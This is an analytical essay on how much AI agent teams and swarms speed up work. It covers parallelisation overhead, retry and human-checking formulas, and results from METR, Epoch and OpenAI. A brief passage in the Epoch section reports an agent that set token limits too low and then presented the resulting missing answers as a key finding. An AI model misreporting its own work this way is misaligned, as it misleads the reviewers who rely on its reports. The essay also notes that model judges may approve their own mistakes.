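The graph leaves out the work that dividing the job creates. Somebody has to write instructions for each agent, combine the results and sort out conflicts, such as two agents changing the same line of code. If writing the instructions for the library takes an hour and merging each agent's work takes 15 minutes, one agent after another, the team of six needs 12.5 hours instead of 10, which makes it 3.2 times as fast as one agent.

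A team can even be so large that it is slower than a small one. If W hours of work divide evenly among N agents, and merging takes g hours per agent, then:

time = W/N + g × N

If N agents split W hours of work evenly and each agent adds g hours of merging, the job takes W/N + gN hours. That time is shortest when N is √(W/g). For 30 hours of work and 15 minutes of merging per agent, 11 agents are fastest, at about 5.5 hours. Five agents take 7.25 hours and 30 agents take 8.5. Conflicts can grow faster than this formula assumes, because five agents form 10 pairs whose work might conflict and 30 agents form 435.

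*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured these costs in teams of agents that built web applications. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose again, while the team's total kept rising. This result is about tokens rather than time, so eight agents may not be the fastest team.

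The software that starts the agents and passes their results along adds much less time. *GraphWorkflow 提速 62.5% 后，Agent 蜂群真正要解决的是组织问题* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that a new scheduler cut this overhead by up to 62.5% on graphs of 10 to 200 steps. But the steps in that test could be empty, with no model calls. In real work, a call takes hundreds of milliseconds or more, so saving a few milliseconds of scheduling hardly matters.

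### Teams that search

Companies have published figures for several large teams of agents, often called swarms. Only two of the four cases below compare the team's speed with one agent's.

| Case | Agents | Clock time | Cost | Compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi's agent swarm | Up to 300 | Not given | Not given | About 4.5 times as fast |
| Anthropic's research system | 3 to 5, plus a lead agent | Not given | About 4 times the tokens | Up to about 10 times as fast |
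| Anthropic's C compiler | 16 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Not timed |
| OpenAI's disease run | 1,946 | 32 minutes | Not given | Better reports, by experts' judgment |

Searching is easy to divide because each agent can read different pages. Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, says its swarm can use up to 300 agents and make more than 4,000 tool calls. In the company's own tests, large searches ran about 4.5 times as fast as with one agent working through the steps in order. If the tests used close to 300 agents, that is a small gain, and by Amdahl's law it would mean about 22% of the original time went to work the agents couldn't share.

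Anthropic's research system gained more from fewer agents. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 divides a question among three to five agents running the smaller Sonnet 4. This sometimes cut research time by about 90%, a tenfold speedup. Five agents can't produce a tenfold speedup just by dividing the same work, so the rest of the speedup presumably came from each agent making several tool calls at once. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with 4 times for a single agent. Anthropic warned that most coding has fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

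### A compiler built by 16 agents

In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described a team of 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the agents produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks. The compiler could compile Linux for three types of processor.

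There was no lead agent. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made one of them choose a different task. After finishing, an agent merged the others' changes into its copy, sent its own work back and released the task. Changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts.

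This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could pick a different one. It stopped working when the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so they made no more progress than one agent would have.

Carlini got the team making progress again by changing the test. The new version compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the selected files. Different agents could test different selections and find different bugs, so a job that had seemed sequential became many separate tasks.

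Carlini didn't time a single agent on the same project, but the token count allows a rough comparison. The agents wrote 140 million tokens. At 60 tokens per second, one agent would need 27 days just to write them. The team finished in two weeks, so it was at least about twice as fast as one agent working at that speed. Sixteen agents writing in parallel would need only about 40 hours, so the rest of the two weeks must have gone to things like running tests, waiting for the model's first token, or periods when some agents weren't running.

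The cost of just under $20,000 excludes Carlini's own work, most of which went into designing the tests and the agents' environment. The compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on some processors, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review by Chris Lattner, who created the compiler project LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed, and concluded that design and stewardship matter more when AI automates the implementation.

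### 1,946 agents in 32 minutes

In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research announced a much larger run. PerturbAI had disrupted 1,947 disease-associated genes in mouse brains and recorded the effects in more than 7.7 million cells. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that 1,946 agents connected these results with the scientific literature in 32 minutes. 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026) describes how some agents analysed the cells' responses while others searched for papers. The system then combined their findings into a graph linking genes, cell responses and possible mechanisms.

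OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes its agents as finding clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's "in minutes instead of months". The months are an estimate, because the researchers didn't time any people. They assumed a reading time for each gene disruption and each paper, and calculated that one person working through them one at a time would need months to a year.

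Even if the estimate is right, most of the speed came from the number of agents. If all 1,946 ran for the full 32 minutes, they used about 1,040 hours of run time. Three months to a year of human work is about 500 to 2,000 hours. The team was therefore roughly 900 to 3,800 times as fast as one person, but each agent worked at about half to twice a person's speed. If some agents finished early, the speed per agent was higher.

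The comparison with a single agent concerned quality. In the largest workload, the team cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11. Experts compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written them. In 60 judgments, they preferred the team's report 45 times and the single agent's 10 times, with five ties. The experts were choosing the explanation they preferred, and laboratory experiments still have to show whether the explanations are correct. A treatment has to wait for those experiments, and adding more agents wouldn't shorten them.

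### When a team does worse than one agent

A job that is hard to divide may come out worse if a team attempts it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
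- In a centralised team, a lead agent divides the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with one another.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent and also lets the other agents talk to each other.

The table shows how the best and worst teams changed the success rate on five of the six sets.

| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
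| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

These percentages are relative changes in success, not speed. Centralised teams raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, and independent teams lowered it in Minecraft from 56.8% to 17.0%. On the sixth set, of command-line tasks, independent teams did 1.7% better than one agent and centralised teams did 19.2% worse.

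The logs show why the results differ so much. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could see the inventory, so only the agent crafting the wall was useful. In financial analysis, by contrast, separate agents could read news, company filings and reports on operations, and the lead agent could combine what they found.

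The study's best-known figures are its error amplification factors, which were 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised teams, where a lead agent checks the work. These factors are estimates of how much extra computation resulted from coordination failures, not of how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Single agents failed 53% of tasks, so no team could have failed 17 times as often. Independent teams failed 63%, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate, and centralised teams failed 54%. Checking reduced the failure rate, but by a much smaller proportion than it reduced the amplification factor.

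Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse than one agent when the single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This was their most robust statistical result. A team has less room to improve on such tasks, and coordination still adds overhead.

The study is less informative about how much time a team can save. Teams and single agents had the same total budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, so every message between agents left fewer tokens for the task. A company in a hurry would give a team more tokens. The budget was also much smaller than the 100,000 tokens or more that GPT-5 typically used for an hour of human work on METR's tasks.

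Turn counts are indirect evidence of time. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralised team took 27.7. Divided among three or four agents, that is seven to nine turns each, so working in parallel didn't reduce the turns per agent. Each turn was probably shorter, since the total token count was the same. Extrapolating from their data, Kim and colleagues predict 157 turns for a team of ten, or about 16 per agent. When they tested teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and the gains for centralised teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro diminished beyond five.

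### What ten times as many agents are worth

Economists who model research describe the losses in large teams with an exponent, λ:

effective researchers = N^λ

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the research effort. If λ is below 1, researchers waste some effort duplicating one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to swarms. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord found that giving a swarm ten times as many agents improves its results as much as giving a single agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens. That puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

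| Agents | Effective agents if λ = 0.5 | Effective agents if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 15,800 |

In one of Ord's examples, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent for the same performance. Each agent in the swarm therefore wrote half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. Customers who add more agents get the job done sooner but pay for more tokens. With λ at 0.5, 100 agents would finish 10 times faster than one agent and use 10 times as many tokens. With λ at 0.7, they would finish 25 times faster and use 4 times as many.

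Some swarms may do better than this. Kilo, which sells tools for coding agents, says that swarms of GPT-6 Astra agents solved hard problems at a lower total cost. The agents posted their findings and failures in a shared chat, which reduced duplicated work, and they stopped once one of them had the answer. This is a vendor's account of its own tests, but the method is a plausible way to raise λ.

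Predicting the speedup for a particular job requires its dependency graph, because N^λ grows without limit as agents are added, while the job's critical path limits the actual gain. With λ at 0.5, the formula predicts that 100 agents would finish the library's website 10 times as fast as one agent, but the critical path allows only 4 times.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes the same objection to standard models of economic growth, in which enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose productivity won't double in ten minutes however many engineers it hires, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

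Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the model. Effective research is limited by the number of researchers or by the "parallelization technology" available to divide and combine their work, whichever is scarcer. Trammell gives Anthropic's agent teams as one example of this technology. Carlini's kernel test fits the description well, since it let 16 agents do useful work where only one could before.

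The ceiling matters for forecasts in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, and so on. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, it has no effect and progress keeps accelerating. If it rises more slowly but still faster than technology in general, progress accelerates less sharply. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making progress accelerate indefinitely. Trammell notes that economists have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises.

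### Ramez Naam's doubts about swarms

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that swarms of agents can solve many problems faster but are much less useful for solving harder ones. Gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as the number of agents rises, and may stop altogether. Naam therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He acknowledges that there are fewer experiments than he would like and that better ways to divide work could change his conclusion.

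Ord's results support part of this argument. If a hundred agents achieve only as much as one agent using 10 to 25 times as many tokens, they can solve only the problems that one agent could solve by thinking that much longer. Naam argued in an earlier essay that extra thinking time also brings steeply diminishing returns. But Clark points out that a λ of 0.5 to 0.7, which is higher than Ord had hoped, is similar to what economists find for human researchers and high enough that swarms could make runaway AI progress more likely.

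Another reply is that copies of a model can work together more easily than people can. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge and context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. This could allow a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work at once. But agents don't share context automatically. Carlini's agents started each session with no memory of the project and spent a lot of time orienting themselves, so Carlini had them keep detailed notes for their successors.

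Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could train copies to think differently, and the Huxiu article mentions a preprint in which two agents that differed sometimes performed as well as more than ten similar ones. Mixing existing models is less promising. When Kim and colleagues tried it, centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only the stronger model, and decentralised teams scored 2 points higher.

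Swarms can also try many approaches to one problem at once. Suppose there are ten plausible approaches, each takes 5 hours to test, and exactly one works. An agent that tries them one by one needs 27.5 hours on average, while ten agents testing one each need 5. The ten agents finish 5.5 times as fast but use 50 hours of run time instead of 27.5. This only works if someone can list useful approaches in advance and recognise the one that succeeded. If the solution depends on an idea that none of the agents has, adding more copies of them won't help.

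The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, mentions OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many people credit the solution to a large swarm. That is a serious counterexample to the view that swarms only speed up easy work, but nobody can say how much the swarm contributed beyond speed without a long run by a single agent for comparison. Smith also doubts that the question matters much while the models keep improving quickly.

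Trammell proposes an experiment that could help settle the dispute. Researchers would give larger and larger teams of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure each team's progress over a fixed period. They could then see how large a team can get before extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

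## Correcting for failures, retries and human checking

A speed ratio from a timed comparison describes one successful attempt. Other attempts fail, and somebody has to check each result to see whether it worked. An organisation that wants to know how soon it will have usable work should measure the average time per accepted result, including the time spent on failed attempts and checking.

### Time per accepted result

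Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, takes a run time of T, and needs a check that takes C. If the check is always right and the agent tries again after every failure, then:

time per accepted result = (T + C) / p

Each attempt takes T + C, and an agent that succeeds with probability p on each attempt needs 1/p attempts on average. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that a failure doesn't change the probability that the next attempt will succeed.

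For example, if a person does a job in 4 hours and an agent takes 24 minutes per attempt, the speed ratio is 10. If three quarters of the agent's attempts succeed and a reviewer needs 36 minutes to check each one, an accepted result takes (24 + 36)/0.75 = 80 minutes on average, and the ratio falls to 3. The table lists changes that would raise the ratio.

| Change | Minutes per accepted result | Speed ratio |
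|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 3 |
| Agent twice as fast | 64 | 3.8 |
| Agent instant | 48 | 5 |
| Every attempt succeeds | 60 | 4 |
| Checking takes half as long | 56 | 4.3 |
| Checking takes no time | 32 | 7.5 |

Checking matters most here because it takes 48 of the 80 minutes. However fast the agent becomes, the ratio can't exceed p × H/C, where H is the person's time. The limit here is 5.

Using the agent saves more labour than elapsed time. The reviewer spends 48 minutes per accepted result, a fifth of the 4 hours that the job would take by hand. Writing the instructions adds to both labour and elapsed time, but only once per job, because retries can reuse them. If the instructions take 10 minutes to write, an accepted result takes 90 minutes, which is 2.7 times as fast as doing the job by hand.

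Each attempt here takes an hour, including the check, and saves four hours if it works. An attempt therefore saves time on average only if its chance of success, p, is above (T + C)/H, or 25%. Below that, giving the job to a person straight away is quicker.

The formula can also compare two agents. In OpenAI's OSWorld 2.0 simulations, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. If these scores were success rates, Astra would need 55 minutes per success and Sol would need 114. Astra's speed advantage would grow from 1.9 times to 2.1 times because it fails less often. If a person spent 30 minutes checking each result, the advantage would shrink to 1.7 times. The scores may include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so these times are rough.

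### Why a second attempt often fails too

In practice, repeated attempts at a task are often not independent. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate would be 50%, but retries would help much less than if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

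| Attempts allowed | Solved if attempts were independent | Solved with GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 66.7% |

Retries help only with the mixed third of tasks, so they can't raise the share solved above two thirds. Each failure also makes it more likely that the agent can't do the task. The first attempt succeeds half the time, but the next attempt's chance of success falls to 1 in 6 after one failure, 1 in 10 after two and 1 in 18 after three. If the break-even chance is 25%, as in the worked case, the user should hand the job to a person after the first failure.

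Some of the third of tasks that the agent failed every time may still be possible for it. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a 10% chance of success would fail all six more than half the time. But at 10%, a success takes ten attempts on average, and in the worked example ten attempts with their checks would take 10 hours, compared with 4 hours for a person.

METR's results page gives this split only for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Newer models can do much longer tasks, so they probably won't fail at the same third of two-hour tasks. They may still show a similar pattern on tasks near the limit of their abilities.

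Agents fail repeatedly partly because each retry starts with the same model, instructions and tools. The *Buildrix* agents succeeded in 5% of runs with the engineers' first task descriptions and 76% with clarified ones. Even if the attempts had been independent, a success with the first description would have taken about 20 runs, or 3 hours at the average of 9 minutes each. Spending the median 65 minutes on clarifying the task and then running the agent until it succeeded would have taken about 77 minutes, and a reviewer would have had one or two results to check instead of 20.

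A retry can also do better than the formula predicts. If the check produces useful information, such as the error message from a failed test, the agent can use it in the next attempt, and p goes up. Switching to a different model or supplying a missing file may also raise p.

### Several attempts at once

A user in a hurry can start several attempts at once instead of waiting for each to fail. This costs more, because the user also pays for attempts that turn out to be unnecessary.

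O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites Artificial Analysis, which found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on its Intelligence Index. The table applies these averages to a model with GPT-5's pattern of successes and failures and assumes a program checks each result instantly.

| Plan | Solved | Average time | Average cost per task | Cost per solved task |
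|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 45 minutes | $27 | $53 |
| Up to three, one after another | 62.5% | 86 minutes | $51 | $81 |
| Three at once | 62.5% | 45 minutes | $80 | $127 |

Running the three attempts at once saves 41 minutes per task and costs $29 more. That is a reasonable price if an engineer is waiting for the answer, but a waste of money if the task runs overnight. The extra cost is smaller if the attempts vary in length, since the user can stop the others as soon as one passes.

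Parallel attempts save less time when a person checks the results. If each check takes 36 minutes, a reviewer who reads the three results one by one and stops at the first good one needs 69 minutes on average, the same as with serial retries. Reading all three to pick the best takes 108 minutes.

A majority vote avoids having a person read every attempt, but it works only on tasks that the agent usually gets right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the agent answers it three times. If each answer has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 78% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right 35% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. Voting works better when wrong answers differ, as they might in a long calculation, but it doesn't help when every attempt makes the same mistake.

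### Work that a program can check

Some results are much easier to check than others. A program can run a test suite on a thousand attempts, or measure how fast the code from each one runs, without taking up anyone's time. Only a person can decide whether a research plan is worth pursuing or whether a chart shows clearly what it is meant to show.

In mathematics, a program can verify a formal proof step by step, but an expert has to read a proof written in ordinary prose. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results, including formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. OpenAI made more fixes later in the month. Anyone who had timed these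 results up to their release would have counted the withdrawn manuscripts as finished.

Passing an automatic test doesn't guarantee that a person would accept the work. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the whole result than under automatic scoring. The p in the formula should therefore be the success rate under the standard the organisation uses. That rate may be well below the benchmark rate.

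Checks also let some bad results through. If a check wrongly accepts a share e of the failed attempts, then:

share of accepted results that are wrong = (1 − p) × e / (p + (1 − p) × e)

With e at 10%, about 3% of the accepted results are wrong when p is 75%, and 23% when p is 25%. A reviewer who checks easier and harder work equally carefully will therefore accept far more errors in the harder work.

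Retrying makes it more likely that a wrong result will be accepted. On a task that the agent can't do at all, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing a wrong result that passes the check. With GPT-5's pattern and unlimited retries, the third of tasks that the agent can't do would all eventually end in an accepted wrong answer. Limiting the number of attempts therefore reduces accepted errors as well as saving time.

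Human checking also limits how much many agents can achieve together. If N agents work on separate tasks and M reviewers check the results, the throughput is:

accepted results per hour = p × min(N/T, M/C)

Here T and C are in hours. In the worked case, one agent produces 2.5 results per hour and one reviewer can check 1.7, so adding agents without more reviewers would only make the queue longer. A hundred agents would need 150 reviewers, and together they would produce 1,500 accepted results in an eight-hour day. Without agents, the same 150 people could do 300 of these jobs a day. Throughput therefore rises fivefold, which is again the limit set by checking.

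Filtering attempts with a quick automated test can reduce the reviewers' work even if the test can't replace them. Suppose half of all attempts are good, and the test rejects four in five of the bad ones and none of the good ones. Reviewers then check only 60 of every 100 attempts, which is 1.2 checks per accepted result instead of 2.

### OpenAI's delegated research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides data on how the company's own researchers use coding agents in real work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished a delegated task without human intervention.

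| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Making an agent more reliable can save as much time as making it faster. Suppose a task takes a person 3 hours, and each attempt by an agent takes 18 minutes plus 20 minutes of checking. If the agent retries after each failure, a success rate of 23% would give an average of 165 minutes per accepted result, only slightly faster than the person. At 46%, the average would fall to 83 minutes, or 2.2 times as fast as the person, with no change in the agent's run time per attempt.

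The averages hide large differences between types of task. From August 1 to October 18, OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. If attempts were independent within each type, a success would take an average of 1.3 attempts for the first and 4 for the second, or 2.6 per task for an equal mix of the two. Applying the formula to the mix's average success rate of 52% would give only 1.9 attempts.

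A manager who knows both rates can also decide separately for each task whether to use agents. With the costs from the worked case, agents would be clearly worth using to monitor training runs. For writing inference code, their success rate would be right at the break-even point of 25%, and correlated failures would push the rate for retries below it.

The 54% of shorter tasks that agents didn't finish alone are not all lost work. Sometimes a researcher steps in with a hint or a correction, and the agent then finishes the job. In an earlier OpenAI report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. If a failed attempt can be saved by a person who spends F on repairing it, the formula becomes:

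time per accepted result = T + C + (1 − p) × F

If each repair takes 30 minutes, the three-hour task takes 54 minutes on average at a 46% success rate. The speed ratio is then 3.3, compared with 2.2 when failed attempts are started again. Repairing is faster than starting again if the repair time F is less than (T + C)/p, which is 83 minutes in this example.

OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better models. The researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI cautioned that their choices may have changed between March and October. If they learned to delegate more of the tasks agents do well, the success rate would have risen even with the same model. If they delegated harder tasks instead, the models improved more than the rise in the success rate reflects. The human times are also estimates, so some tasks may be in the wrong time band.

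The effect of better delegation is welcome for an organisation that wants to predict its own results, because the organisation's p depends on the tasks it gives to agents as well as on the models.

### Epoch AI's grading of its own work

Epoch AI tested agents against the standard it expects of its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, from October 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch's work, including graphic design, short research reports and research on data centres. Each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

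*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%. This score is the average share of the grading criteria that their work met, so it can't serve as p in the formula. Epoch would accept work without changes only if it scored 100%. If a task had ten criteria and an agent had a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would meet all ten 1.3% of the time. Even with a 95% chance per criterion, it would meet all ten 60% of the time.

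Criteria aren't independent or equally difficult. Hong and her co-authors point out that the agents may have met mostly the easier ones. For example, the agents could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into practical experiments.

A reviewer may have to understand an agent's work in detail to catch a mistake. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the conclusions could easily have accepted them. Finding the error required checking the experiment's setup, and fixing it required rerunning at least part of the experiment.

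In the second round, published on November 17, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, even though these two lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Having a model check the work instead of a person is risky, because language models used as judges tend to favour their own output and may approve their own mistakes.

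On tasks like these, an agent could keep retrying and never produce perfect work, so its value depends on how long people need to repair its drafts. Suppose an employee would take 8 hours to write a report, and an agent produces a draft in 30 minutes. If the employee needs an hour to check the draft and 3 hours to fix it, the report is ready after 4.5 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. If the fixes take 7 hours because the draft addressed the wrong question, the report takes 8.5 hours, longer than without the agent. Epoch's scores don't include repair times, so we can't tell from them which case is more common.

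A small improvement in quality can matter a lot if it removes the need for corrections. When an agent meets 60% to 80% of the criteria, someone still has to correct its work, but at 100% they only have to check it. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

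### METR's trials with developers

A randomised trial can avoid estimating p, T and C separately. It compares how long whole jobs take with and without AI, so the measured time already includes failed attempts, checking and repairs. METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools.

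Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) notes that the developers believed AI had made them faster. A developer who watches an agent write code in a minute can easily forget the time spent correcting it, so impressions of speed are a poor substitute for timing the whole job.

The 19% applies to AI tools from early 2025 and says little about current ones. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. This time, AI seemed to save time:

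| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% reduction in time means the returning developers worked about 1.2 times as fast. Both later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. But METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the experiment missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

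Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. The lower pay rate, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably led more to refuse. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving out even one such task can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. A trial of the first nine would find no speedup. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a speedup of 1.9 times.

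Developers who used several agents were also hard to time, because many worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a task takes 2 hours without AI. With an agent, it takes an hour of the developer's attention and 2 hours of waiting, which the developer spends on another task. The task then takes 50% longer with AI if we count elapsed time, but half as long if we count only the developer's working time on it. A record that mixes the two measures could give almost any result in between.

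METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup has grown since early 2025. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, which might persuade more developers to work without AI. It might also assign everyone the same tasks, so that developers couldn't hold back the ones that suit AI. It could instead have each developer use AI for every task or for none, but then the people who most want to use AI would be even more likely to stay away.

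## What organisations that use agents have recorded

METR's trials timed individual tasks. Organisations that use agents record everything the agents do, including how long they run, what their tokens cost and what code they change. A few organisations have also measured whether using agents makes their products improve faster. The gain is usually smaller on each of these measures than on the one before.

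### From run time to progress

Suppose a software company increases its agents' run time tenfold, from 20 hours a day to 200. Some of the new runs fail, and others do odd jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, so the company accepts only five times as many code changes. New versions still need design decisions, testing and approval, so it releases only twice as many. Customers care about only some of the new features, so sales grow by only 30%.

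Amdahl's law explains part of the loss, because faster coding leaves the other steps as slow as before. Progress may also depend on things that agents can't supply, such as chips for experiments. People also tend to do the most valuable work first, so the extra work is usually worth less.

The gain doesn't always shrink. If the company has fifty finished designs waiting for a programmer, five times as much code could mean five times as many new features until the designs run out.

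### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI published an account of how its research organisation uses agents. It counts every eight hours of agent run time as one agent-workday, regardless of what the agent produced. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per workday of human labour. Before June, their total run time had been less than the staff's working time.

One agent running around the clock accumulates three eight-hour agent-workdays a day. If it also runs at weekends while its user works five days, it accumulates 21 a week, or 4.2 per human workday. Run time also includes waiting for tools and failed attempts, so three agent-workdays per human workday doesn't mean that each researcher gained three colleagues.

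The numbers had grown considerably by October, according to The Rundown AI's summary of OpenAI's November update. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the highest spending figure.

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | November update |
|---|---|---|
| Average run time per researcher | 3.1 agent-workdays | 5.7 agent-workdays |
| Median spending per day | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Heavy users' spending per day | Over $7,000 (90th percentile) | Up to $23,000 |

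The spending figures value tokens at the prices OpenAI charges customers, so they overstate what the company pays. They also show how unevenly people use agents. If a tenth of the staff used at least $7,000 of tokens a day and the next 40% at least $600, the average was at least $940, well above the median. Dividing $940 by 24.8 hours of run time gives at least $38 per agent-hour, compared with the $23 estimated from developers' logs. This may be because heavy users run more expensive models or give their agents longer inputs.

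Median spending quadrupled in about two months, while average run time rose by a factor of 1.8. Spending may have grown faster because ordinary users were catching up with heavy ones, or because an hour of run time became more expensive.

Researchers are also running more agents at once. In October, the daily peak averaged at least four agents for more than two thirds of them. OpenAI's count includes subagents, which are agents started by other agents. An average of 5.7 agent-workdays equals 5.7 agents running for a full eight-hour day, or 1.9 running around the clock.

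### What the agents did with the time

OpenAI used a model to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks with a known outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human help, so a researcher who starts one can't count on having that time free for other work.

The agents wrote research code, gave technical help and monitored training runs. Only a minimal share of their output tokens went to high-level planning. In interviews for the November update, staff criticised the agents' research judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They also said that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, so the division of labour between people and agents may be changing.

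Some of the time saved shows up as lower demand for technical support. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main support channels. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. These declines are better evidence of a benefit than run time, because the agents replaced help that colleagues used to give.

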